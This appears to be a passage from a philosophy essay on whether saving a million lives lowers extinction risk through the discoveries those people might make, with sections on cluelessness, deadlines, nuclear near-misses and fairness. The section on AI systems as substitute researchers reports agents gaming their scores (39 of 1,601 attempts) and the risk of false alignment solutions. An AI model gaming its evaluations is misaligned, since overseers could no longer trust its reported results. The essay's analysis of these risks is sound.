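If *M* is 3, a million people lower the risk by 1.8 in a million, as the table shows. Dividing the credit equally would overstate their contribution. The world has a 95 percent chance of finding a solution, and if each million people are credited with one part in 8,200 of that chance, the same *s* gives a reduction of 11.6 in a million.

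The larger figure is an average contribution, while the smaller one is a marginal contribution, the difference a million people make when everybody else is still there. They differ because the chance of success falls more slowly than the number of people. If half the world's population vanished, *M* would fall from 3 to 1.5, but the chance of a solution would only fall from 95 to 78 percent.

The average and marginal contributions are nearly the same when finders are very rare, but when *M* is 10, the average is about 2,200 times the marginal. Setiya's choice is whether to save one more million people, so the marginal figure is the right one. Dividing humanity's total achievement by the number of people exaggerates what the million would add.

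The same thing happens in a field with many separate problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines a field of 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, with people working on all of them at once. The first 1,000 units of effort solve 58 problems, and the next 1,000 solve only 23 more. He argues that in fields like this each doubling of effort tends to produce the same benefit, under a wide range of assumptions about how researchers choose what to work on. His model fits the version of the more-people argument that relies on many competent people making small improvements, but not the lost Beethoven objection, because it assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. When one discovery is worth far more, he recommends modeling the field as a single problem.

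### Failing together

The finder model makes a large crowd look extremely reliable. With ten expected finders, everyone fails only once in 22,000 times. But the model assumes that people fail independently, which is hard to believe because people often fail for the same reason. The problem may be harder than anyone thought, it may require an instrument nobody has built, or every university may be teaching the same mistaken theory.

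Suppose we think there is a 90 percent chance that the problem is fairly easy, with eleven expected finders, and a 10 percent chance that it is hard, with only one. We still expect ten finders, but the chance that everyone fails is now 3.7 percent, more than 800 times as high as before. Saving an average million people lowers the risk by 0.45 in a million, compared with 0.0055 when we assumed *M* was 10 for certain. Nearly all of the gain comes from the possibility that the problem is hard.

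So the number of people searching isn't enough to support the replaceability reply, because a thousand laboratories that all rely on the same assumption may provide little more safety than one.

But shared failure doesn't always help the objector. Suppose instead that the problem is impossible to solve in the bad case, which still has a 10 percent chance. The chance that everyone fails rises to 10 percent, but the gain from saving the million falls to about 0.002 in a million, because they would have failed too. The objector needs a reason for failure that affects nearly everyone but would not have affected the person who died.

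One such reason is that a small group with a different way of thinking may contribute more to the search than its size would imply. The people Diaconis asked for help with his problem in America had been trained in much the same tradition, while Soviet mathematicians had a different one. The value of such groups would be a good argument for protecting unusual schools of research, but it is a weaker argument for saving a million people chosen at random, because most of them would learn from the same textbooks as other scientists if they became scientists at all.

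### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem is the extreme case of shared failure. He supposes that the problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*. People solve it completely once they have put in *D* units of effort, and not at all before then. He admits that this is a simplification, since researchers differ and some get lucky. In this model nobody is a Beethoven, because everyone's effort adds to the same total, and they all fail if it doesn't reach *D*.

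But we don't know *D*. We can estimate fairly well what it would take to give every child a laptop, because that means doing a familiar thing many times. We can't estimate as well for nuclear fusion, or for any question that someone only has to answer once. Cotton-Barratt has in mind problems so uncertain that we wouldn't put more than a 30 percent chance on *D* lying between any number and ten times that number.

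For such a problem he proposes spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the effort, so *D* is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. If the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success after *z* units is ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of effort inside the range adds the same amount to the chance of success. The chance that one extra unit turns failure into success is 1 ÷ (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

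To apply this to the million, suppose that *D* has a 50 percent chance of lying within a range of four orders of magnitude, say 1 to 10,000 units, and that humanity's total effort before the deadline will also fall in that range. The other 50 percent covers easier and harder problems, including impossible ones. If the million would contribute an average amount, saving them raises the total effort by one part in 8,200. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so this adds 0.5 × (1/8,200) ÷ 9.21, or 6.6 in a million, to the chance of a solution. With *s* again at 10 percent, it cuts extinction risk by 0.66 in a million.

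That is less than the rival option achieves, and a little less than the seven-eighths of one in a million that saving the million requires. A small change in the assumptions would reverse the result, though. With a range of three orders of magnitude, the figure rises to 0.88 in a million, almost exactly what is needed, and with two it is 1.3 in a million.

In the finder model the answer changed by a factor of 800 between *M* = 1 and *M* = 10, but here it is the same wherever humanity's effort ends up within the range. The two models agree if we are also uncertain about *M*. If we put a 50 percent chance on *M* being between 0.01 and 100, spread evenly over its logarithm, and assume that otherwise the million make no difference, the average cut in risk is again 0.66 in a million. So the very low figure for ten finders and the high figure for one both come from being too sure about *M*.

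If people have worked on a problem for a long time without solving it, Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the range they have passed and scales up the probabilities for the rest. He compares this with a version that starts from even greater ignorance. In that version, the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is α/*z*, where α reflects how hard such problems usually are. In both versions, the more effort people have put in, the less one more unit is likely to achieve. The α version also implies that the problem is certainly solvable, which we often don't know.

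The model works less well if we know something about how a solution would have to be reached. A new vaccine might need a long series of trials however clever its inventor is, so there would be no chance of success until people had done at least that much work. Or people may already have a slow but certain method, such as fitting every large building with better air filters. A little more effort could then be worth a great deal if they are close to finishing, and much less if they are far away.

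Cotton-Barratt points out in his follow-up on cost-effectiveness that if you don't do a piece of research, others usually do it later. Losing someone would therefore usually delay a discovery, not prevent it. Suppose that with the million alive, humanity would solve a problem after fifty years of steady work. Without them, the total effort grows more slowly by one part in 8,200, and the solution arrives about two days late. For most discoveries, that would be a small loss. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for discoveries that people need only once, such as how to break the code of a single message. A threat with a deadline is similar, and the two days matter only if the deadline falls within them.

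### Effects that nobody can foresee

All these estimates leave out nearly everything the million people would do with their lives. Each person would affect thousands of others, and some of those effects would last for centuries. If we can't foresee most of the consequences, it may seem pointless to calculate a few of them to two significant figures.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts with an example much smaller than saving a million lives, in which you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so different children are born and live different lives. These effects don't fade with time. They don't cancel out either, because the sum of a long series of random gains and losses tends to drift further from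 zero, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

Greaves argues that these effects nevertheless cancel when we work out expected values. You can imagine a chain of events in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, and an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Since you have no reason to think either more likely, you should give them the same probability, and then they make no difference to what you should do. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, by which we should treat possibilities as equally likely when our evidence favours none of them. The principle leads to contradictions if we apply it carelessly. If you know nothing about a book's cover, it seems to imply both that the probability of red is one half, since the book is either red or it isn't, and that it is much lower, since red is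 one colour among many. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be true, because we can't do without it in science or everyday life, and that it clearly applies in the case of the old lady.

She calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to think that one option would have much better unforeseen effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her main example is a charity that saves children from malaria. Saving them probably increases the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out, as we did with the two stories about the dictator.

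*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) suggests a test for which kind of cluelessness a case involves. Some causes work in a wide range of circumstances, as a switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, while others work only if a great many other things happen to go a particular way. If a mosquito net saves someone who, after many coincidences, becomes a brutal military leader, the donation is the second kind of cause, and Friederich thinks donors can ignore the possibility. The lost Beethoven seems to be a similar case with a good outcome, so it looks as if donors can ignore that too.

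This is convincing about any particular child, but not about a million of them. Greaves counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable if our choice changes its probability in a definite way. The finder model assumes that more people reliably means more finders. If that is right, the effect belongs in the calculation.

The model leaves out the dangers that more people could also bring. Once we add those, we have the kind of conflicting reasons that Greaves describes. Friederich answers that donors can investigate systematic effects one at a time. He notes, for example, that GiveWell has looked at whether nets encourage resistance to insecticide, distort local markets or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and found that these problems probably don't outweigh the benefits. This is reassuring about the nets, but no study of a health programme could detect a change of one in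 a million in the risk of extinction, in either direction.

The rival option has the same problem. In Setiya's choice we are told that it lowers the risk by one in a million, but real projects to prevent extinction may backfire. Friederich mentions that reducing nuclear stockpiles might tempt a country to strike first, and that research on dangerous pathogens might lead to a laboratory accident. He thinks such projects are usually harder to check than health charities, because a charity has a record that others can examine. A donor who decides against saving the million because the distant effects are too uncertain has no good reason to be more confident about the alternative.

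*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. In August 2026 the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) invited responses to a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that we understand the consequences of our actions too coarsely to say which of two options has the higher expected value. On his view, we can't compare the options at all, which is different from judging them equally good.

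*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, one of the entries written for the event, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), describes a way of choosing anyway. We set aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better and add up the effects on the people who remain. If nobody can tell which option is better for people in the distant future, this rule drops them from the comparison, and saving the million wins easily. But it would win because the million benefit from being alive, regardless of their chance of finding a solution.

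Greaves also considers whether, in such cases, we should keep every set of probabilities that fits the evidence rather than settle on one. Someone who does this with the finder model might keep both *M* = 1 and *M* = 10. For an average million people, saving them is better on one value and the rival option is better on the other, so it may be indeterminate which option they ought to choose. A sceptic would reply that a rational person picks the probabilities that seem best to them and acts on those. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right. She also observes that we face the same kind of uncertainty when we choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most of us accept it and choose anyway.

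Cotton-Barratt's defence of rough estimates starts from the same fact, that people who decide how to spend money on hard problems already rely on some view of how likely they are to succeed, even if they have never written it down. A crude model lets others see that view and correct it. As an example, he estimates the value of fusion research by guessing that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 percent chance of success by the time total investment reaches 100 times what it is now. The expected benefit is then (1,000 ÷ 5) × 0.5 ÷ ln(100), or about $22 for every dollar spent. He doesn't trust this figure, but he thinks it is high enough to justify a more careful calculation.

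He also points out that a bad guess about difficulty affects the estimate less than we might expect, because difficulty enters the formula only through a logarithm. If success in fusion took 10,000 times as much effort as people have put in so far, rather than 100 times, the estimate would halve. In the dispute over the million, the value of *s* and how likely the people saved are to be finders compared with everyone else are both guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and no logarithm reduces the effect of those errors.

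Even so, *M* × e^(−*M*) can never be more than 0.37, and averaging over different values of *M* can't raise it above that. If *s* is 10 percent, then saving a million average people can lower the risk of extinction by at most 4.5 in a million through their chance of finding a solution. If the rival option lowered it by 10 in a million, the objector would need to show that the threat was more likely or that these people were unusually good at finding solutions, not just that one of them might have been a Beethoven.

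## Deadlines, and AI systems as possible finders

"Someone would have found it eventually" is a good answer for most of science. If the person who would have proved a theorem dies, someone else proves it later, and mathematicians lose only the use of it in the meantime. But an existential threat has a deadline, and if the delay pushes the solution past it, the loss is permanent.

Suppose that a girl who is two in 2026 would discover a vaccine against an engineered disease in 2055, and that someone else would discover it in 2062 if she died. Either discovery would come in time for a deadline of 2080, and both would be too late for a deadline of 2045. Her death decides whether humanity survives only if the deadline falls in the seven years between the two discoveries. The deadline comes before the disease does its worst, because people need time to make and deliver the vaccine.

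We rarely know the deadline, so we have to consider the chance that it falls in the gap. If it is equally likely to fall at any time in the next two centuries, a seven-year gap has a 3.5 percent chance of containing it. Losing a million average people might delay the solution by only two days, and the chance that the deadline falls within those two days is about 1 in 36,500. If there is again a 10 percent chance that the threat is real and that surviving it depends on a discovery, saving the million lowers the risk by about 3 in a million, which is more than the rival option does. So it isn't enough to reply that losing them would only delay the solution slightly. But this estimate assumes that the million start contributing on the first day, which small children can't do.

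Extra people can't always make up for lost time either. One reason is what Ord calls "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Some steps can't start until earlier ones are done, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. If a solution takes ten such steps and the person who would have taken the first one dies, nobody can start the other nine until someone else takes it. Ord is unsure how much this matters, since the examples he knows from business involve delays of a couple of years at most.

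### Minutes to act

In the two best-known stories about one person preventing a nuclear war, the deadline was minutes away. The first took place on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, on the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, told in History Hit's *Vasili Arkhipov*, the submarine was deep underwater and had been out of contact with Moscow for days when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided to arm the torpedo. He needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. According to the EA Forum's *Vasili Arkhipov*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history".

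The accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022) are messier. B-59 had come up at night to charge its batteries, and when Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed the conning tower, they met searchlights, cannon fire and planes flying 20 to 30 metres overhead. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

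None of the people who describe this order witnessed what happened on the tower. Arkhipov gave his only public account in 1997. He left out his own part and said that within a couple of minutes it became clear the planes were firing past the submarine. Savitsky might have noticed that too, especially if he couldn't get down the stairs. Even if he had fired, a full nuclear war might not have followed, and such a war might not have ended humanity. Arkhipov may well have made an enormous difference, but we can't be sure.

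The second story is about Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in charge of a bunker near Moscow. On 26 September 1983, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly decided that the alarm was false. A satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch. Thirty years later, according to the National Security Archive, he was still convinced that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack.

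People disagree about what would have happened then. According to the encyclopaedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear strategy, thought that Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, points out that at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm first. He also argues that Soviet forces would not have launched anything until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Podvig can therefore accept that nobody else at that desk would have done what Petrov did and still think that Petrov was replaceable in his role, because other officers or the launch rules would have prevented a war.

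When there are only minutes to act, only the people already there can take a missing person's place, however many billions are alive elsewhere. This supports the lost Beethoven objection but gives little support to the more-people argument. A million more survivors would not have put a second Arkhipov on the conning tower. If he had died as a child, the navy would have sent another chief of staff, who might have been calmer or might have panicked with the captain.

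### A two-year-old in 2026

A discovery usually takes years, so a child has to grow up before the deadline to have any chance of making one. Artificial intelligence may be the threat that leaves the least time. Many researchers fear that AI systems more capable than people will pursue unintended goals, and that people won't be able to stop them. The solution would be alignment, a reliable way to make such systems do what people intend. The deadline would be the day somebody first runs a system powerful enough to need it.

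Many of the people mosquito nets save are very young. A child who is two in 2026 will turn 25 in 2049, an age at which a future researcher might be finishing a doctorate. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. If this happens twenty years later than that, in 2047, the child will be only 23.

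Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people, might also take much longer. If there is only a 40 percent chance that it arrives by 2050, the child will probably reach 26 first.

These are different events, since AI systems could take over AI research well before they match lawyers and accountants. Neither is exactly the deadline. In the finder model, saving a million people in a poor country lowered the risk by at most 0.1 in a million. If AGI is the deadline, and saved children can help only if it comes after 2050, a 60 percent chance that it does would reduce that maximum to about 0.06 in a million. The date in *AI 2027* would reduce it to zero.

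This argument for saving children has weakened since 2014, when Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. A child who was two in 2014 would be 28 by that date, but a child who is two in 2026 would be only 16.

If the deadline is in the 2030s, only people who already do research or are about to start can meet it. On average, a million people include about 1,300 researchers across all fields, but a million toddlers include none. Whether the million could help in time depends on their ages and where they live. A small field like alignment might also have few people who could replace an experienced researcher who died.

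However, Ord gives a reason to value the child's research more if the deadline is far enough away. He says we are "nearsighted with respect to time", meaning that we see distant threats less clearly. People who work on a threat early may therefore choose the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He makes an exception for early work that sets a better direction or brings more people into the field.

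In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. On that view, a donor shouldn't ignore the later dates, when today's children will be adults.

People also have some control over the deadline, because they decide when to run a powerful system. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long to wait if we count only people who are alive now. He assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would raise their average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once is then better for them than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. Waiting gives researchers time to lower that chance, but 170,000 people die every day. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years.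 If we waited 23 years for today's two-year-olds to grow up, about 1.4 billion people would die in the meantime.

That calculation leaves out future people, whose numbers are the only reason to prefer reducing the risk in Setiya's choice. Bostrom notes that when we count them, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. So someone who would let the million die for the sake of the distant future has a reason to support a long delay, which would give the children time to become researchers.

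### AI systems as substitutes

Someone who gives the replaceability reply can add that the substitute doesn't have to be a person. An AI system may have found the solution by the time the child turns 25. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers automating alignment research especially important, and in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he tries to set out the ways it could fail.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw the model's score and tried again, for up to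 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and a perfect one. The score combined three to five tests, and a method had to improve the model's results on all of them to score above zero. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

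For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

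Chen and his co-authors don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. This is a good reason not to conclude that the agents are better researchers. It matters less for replaceability, since a substitute needs only one attempt to succeed before the deadline. But the attempts were far from independent. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods relied on the same basic technique, so if that technique had failed, nearly all of them would have failed.

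The agents also need a score they can try to raise. Somebody had already noticed each of these faults and worked out how to measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that agents have no such score when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task, which was to answer the main research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

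They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

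Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. Still, together the two studies suggest that the agents did well when someone had defined success in advance, and badly when they had to judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. If alignment needs an insight that nobody knows how to score, agents like these would be poor substitutes for the person who would have had it.

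But companies have released stronger models since then, and the child would be competing with the AI systems of 2049. Any claim about whether the child or an AI system would find the solution is therefore a forecast more than twenty years ahead.

### Whether people could trust the answer

An AI system might also produce something that looks like a solution and isn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the research. Much of alignment research involves judgements that people are bad at checking, such as how far test results from a weak model apply to a powerful one. If people train AI systems to produce research that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Copies of the same system will also tend to make the same mistakes.

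Human scientists make mistakes too, but they can usually correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and the delay endangered nobody. An error in alignment might not become clear until it causes a catastrophe. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* similarly contrasts alignment with research that makes AI more capable, where people can always recover from a failure and try again.

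A false solution could be worse than none, because people who know they have no solution can decide to wait. Chen and his co-authors caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by submitting the same model again in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They could recognise this as cheating because they knew what an honest score would look like, which they might not know for a problem that nobody has solved before.

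Someone who expects AI systems to eventually do most of the work may still conclude that losing a human researcher hardly matters. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* that people apply this reasoning selectively. They say that research on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, makes little counterfactual difference because aligned AI systems can do it later. But AI companies also plan to have AI systems do much of alignment research, so the same reasoning should apply there. DiGiovanni still thinks alignment work is probably more likely to make a difference than s-risk research, but by a smaller margin than people claim.

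The same goes for the choice between mosquito nets and research. A donor has to ask whether an AI system would do the work in time, both for the survivors' future discoveries and for the research the donor funds today. The donor can't dismiss the discoveries because AI systems will make them anyway and still count the research at full value.

The same question can have different answers for both. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI systems helps researchers show that the next one is safe, so the plan depends on the first generation being trustworthy. People can't leave that first check to the systems they are checking. If they get it wrong, later AI research may be useless or harmful, so human work done before the check could matter a great deal even if AI systems do nearly everything afterwards. This is a good reason to discount today's alignment research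 less than research in 2049, and it favours the donor who funds today's research over the one who saves the two-year-old.

DiGiovanni also mentions the task of stopping AI companies from racing one another, which seems hard to delegate to AI systems at all. Success would depend less on a discovery than on whether the leaders of a few companies and governments trust each other enough to slow down.

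## What follows for the value of a single life

When a child dies of malaria, she loses the rest of her life, and other people may lose whatever she would have discovered. The argument about finders concerns only what other people lose. Most of us think her life also mattered because of what it was worth to her. Her death would still be terrible if she would otherwise have spent sixty happy years on a remote farm and never discovered anything.

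Replaceability applies to what people contribute. When a bus driver dies, the company hires someone else and the buses run again, but the driver's husband has still lost his spouse.

### Saving people and creating them

Total utilitarians judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, which seems to make people themselves replaceable too. If a child dies and her parents have another child whose life goes just as well, the total is about the same as if she had lived. A fertility clinic that adds one child to the world also seems to do as much good as mosquito nets that save one. Critics say that utilitarians therefore treat people as mere containers for well-being. Chappell accepts much of what total utilitarians say about the future but thinks this is probably the strongest objection to their theory.

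Utilitarians can reply that the two cases are never equal in practice. A death causes grief and wastes the years that parents and teachers have put into a child, and a new baby undoes neither. This is true, but it makes the loss depend on side effects. Suppose a hundred people have each lived for fifty years. They could live for another fifty, or they could all die painlessly in the same instant and be replaced by a hundred new people. One of Chappell's readers thinks the two futures are equally good if the total well-being is the same, and that we feel otherwise because we can't really imagine a death without the grief and waste it usually brings. That view is consistent, but anyone among the original hundred would find it hard to accept.

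Chappell instead recognises two kinds of reason. We have person-directed reasons to help someone who already exists, or who will exist whatever we do. We also have impersonal reasons to make the world better, including by bringing happy people into it. Both kinds apply to saving a child, but only the impersonal kind applies to creating one. So it is good to create happy people, but better to save the same number.

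He is unsure how much better. If 1 means that creating a life counts for as much as saving one, and 0 means it counts for nothing, he would be most comfortable at around 0.5 and could be persuaded of anything from 0.2 to 0.8. This affects Setiya's choice, because the 8 million expected lives on the other side are people who would not otherwise exist. At 0.5 they count for as much as saving 4 million people, and at 0.2 for as much as saving 1.6 million, so cutting the risk is still better. But the less creating a life counts, the less saving the million has to lower the risk to be as good. It has to lower the risk by 0.75 in a million at 0.5, and by 0.375 in a million at 0.2. If creating a life counts for less than an eighth as much as saving one, saving the million is better even if none of them discovers anything.

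Critics point out that Chappell gives existing people only limited priority, so he would have to agree that replacing everyone alive would be better if the replacements were happy enough. He answers that anyone who lets numbers count has a similar problem, since they may have to sacrifice one person to save enough others who already exist. The comparison is fair, but many people who would accept that sacrifice would still refuse to replace anyone, however happy the newcomers were.

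### Whose lives would count for more?

If we value people for the chance that they will find a solution, we have to value some of them much more than others. The case most favourable to the objector has one expected finder and a 10 percent chance that survival depends on a discovery. If 8 trillion future people are at stake, saving an average person is then worth another 36 lives because of what that person might discover. If the share of researchers in a country is a fair guide to how many finders it has, this added value is over a hundred lives in a rich country and less than one in some poor ones. Each person's life still counts once for its own sake, but in a rich country that is less than 1 percent of the total value of saving them.

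In his doctoral thesis, Beckstead (2013) reached a similar conclusion without counting the people who could find a solution. He argues that, for the world as a whole, what matters most is how our actions shape the next millions, billions or trillions of years. Curing a child's blindness helps the child, but it also frees his parents' time and makes him a more productive worker. If these ripple effects last long enough, they may be worth more than the benefit to the child. Hospice care, by contrast, relieves suffering now but arguably has much smaller ripple effects than better computers.

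Beckstead argues that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He now finds it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He recognises that enlightened humanitarians would ordinarily count the two lives about equally.

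The passage has become notorious. One critic claims that people who think this way reinforce white privilege and want to give to the rich instead of the poor. Defenders reply that Beckstead was making an abstract point about consequences, and that other things are not equal, because saving a life costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one.

Thorstad puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health programmes at about $100, and notes that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose saving a year of life in a rich country costs $30,000, or 300 times as much. People there are only about 125 times as likely to be researchers as people in some poor countries, so even a donor who cared only about research, and could promote it only by saving lives, would save them in those poor countries.

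But this doesn't answer the moral objection. Suppose a rescue boat has one seat left, and a Norwegian and a Malian are equally close to it. Neither would cost more to save, so Beckstead's reasoning favours the Norwegian. He could still agree that the rescuer should toss a coin, because he is asking only which outcome is better and leaves questions of justice aside. Someone who thinks we should always do what has the best consequences can't give that answer. The Malian is less likely to do research partly because he had fewer opportunities, so he would lose the seat for having already been unlucky.

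The facts are also in doubt. If inequality makes societies less stable, favouring people who are already rich could have harmful indirect effects. The number of researchers may also be a poor guide to who changes history permanently. Beckstead thinks the world would have got the light bulb without Thomas Edison, only later, so Edison mainly sped things up. He suggests the rise of Christianity, the writing of the US Constitution and the influence of Marxism as examples of lasting changes of direction. He adds that nobody could have predicted how long the effects of Jesus's life would last. A donor who ranked lives by their expected innovation would probably not have looked in the poor corner of the Roman Empire where Jesus grew up.

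### Patients who would help others

Doctors sometimes have to decide whether to favour patients who are useful to other people. *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016) describes the best-known attempt to favour such patients, which began in Seattle in 1962. A hospital there had opened the first outpatient centre for kidney dialysis, with room for 17 patients, while about 10,000 Americans a year were dying of kidney failure. A committee first ruled out anyone over 45 or unable to pay. It then favoured parents, people with jobs, the educated, and those it thought most able to help others. People called it the "God Committee", and many were appalled. The organisation that distributes organs for transplant in the United States now considers only how urgently patients need an organ, how well they would do with it, how long they have waited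 and how far away they are.

Brock, in *Separate spheres and indirect benefits*, gives a simpler case. There is enough medicine to save either two patients or one surgeon, who will go on to save five other people. Saving those five is an indirect benefit, because they don't need the medicine themselves. If we count them, treating the surgeon saves six people and treating the two patients saves two.

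The argument for counting the five people is that they would be just as dead if we ignored them, and that if we care about consequences, we seem to have no reason to care about only some of them. Brock starts from this argument and asks whether anything outweighs it.

Brock's main answer is fairness. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Broome between a claim, which is something we owe to a particular person, and any other reason for giving them something. Patients have a claim to treatment because they are ill. The surgeon's usefulness may be a reason to treat her, but it doesn't mean we owe her more than we owe the other two. If we pass them over because she is useful, we treat them unfairly. Brock accepts that she could do enough good to justify this, but he thinks it would still be unfair.

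The philosopher Frances Kamm has a different explanation, which starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people solely as a means. The surgeon gets the medicine she needs, so the complaint belongs to the patients we turn away, whom we refuse only because they are not a means to saving anyone else. Kamm accepts some choices of this kind, though. Suppose A, B and C all need a drug, and we can reach only A or B. B is a fast runner who could carry a share to C. Kamm thinks it is fair to choose B because C needs the drug too, whereas the five in the surgeon's case need the surgeon rather than the drug.

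James Griffin objects that this depends on looking at one drug. If we ask how to use medical resources in general, and include doctors among those resources, then saving the surgeon is a way of using them to save lives. Du Toit and Millum make a related objection to Brock, who distinguishes direct from indirect benefits by the purpose of the treatment. We could describe the medicine's purpose as curing the person who takes it or simply as saving lives, and on the second description saving the surgeon's five patients becomes a direct benefit. Du Toit and Millum prefer to call a benefit direct if it goes to the person who receives the treatment. They then argue that being indirect doesn't make a benefit count for less, and that when we feel an indirect benefit shouldn't count, something else about the case is responsible.

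Their best example is a flu pandemic. American plans call for vaccinating the people who make vaccines and those who treat patients first, because everyone else depends on them. This policy has wide support, even though it favours some people for their usefulness. If counting indirect benefits were always wrong, we would have to object to this policy.

But the possible finder is very different from the nurse in a pandemic. We know who the nurses are, what they will do and how soon they will do it. A hospital that favoured children who might one day prevent extinction would have to guess all of this. Brock warns that once we count indirect benefits there is no obvious place to stop, and that prejudice can easily affect the estimates. For example, people tend to undervalue the unpaid work that women do at home. The Seattle committee was only trying to judge what adults would contribute to their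 own city. So one can agree with du Toit and Millum in principle and still refuse to rank patients by their chance of making a great discovery.

If Brock is right about claims, they also matter in Setiya's choice. The million people have a claim to rescue, but it is hard to see how we could owe anything to people who will never exist if we don't act. Cutting the extinction risk would also protect people alive now, who have claims, but one chance in a million of saving 8.2 billion people amounts to only 8,200 expected lives. A person who wants to save the million could therefore appeal to fairness without relying on the lost Beethoven objection. Their opponent would have to argue that there are enough future people to outweigh the unfairness, and Brock allows that this is possible.

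### What five billion dollars would buy

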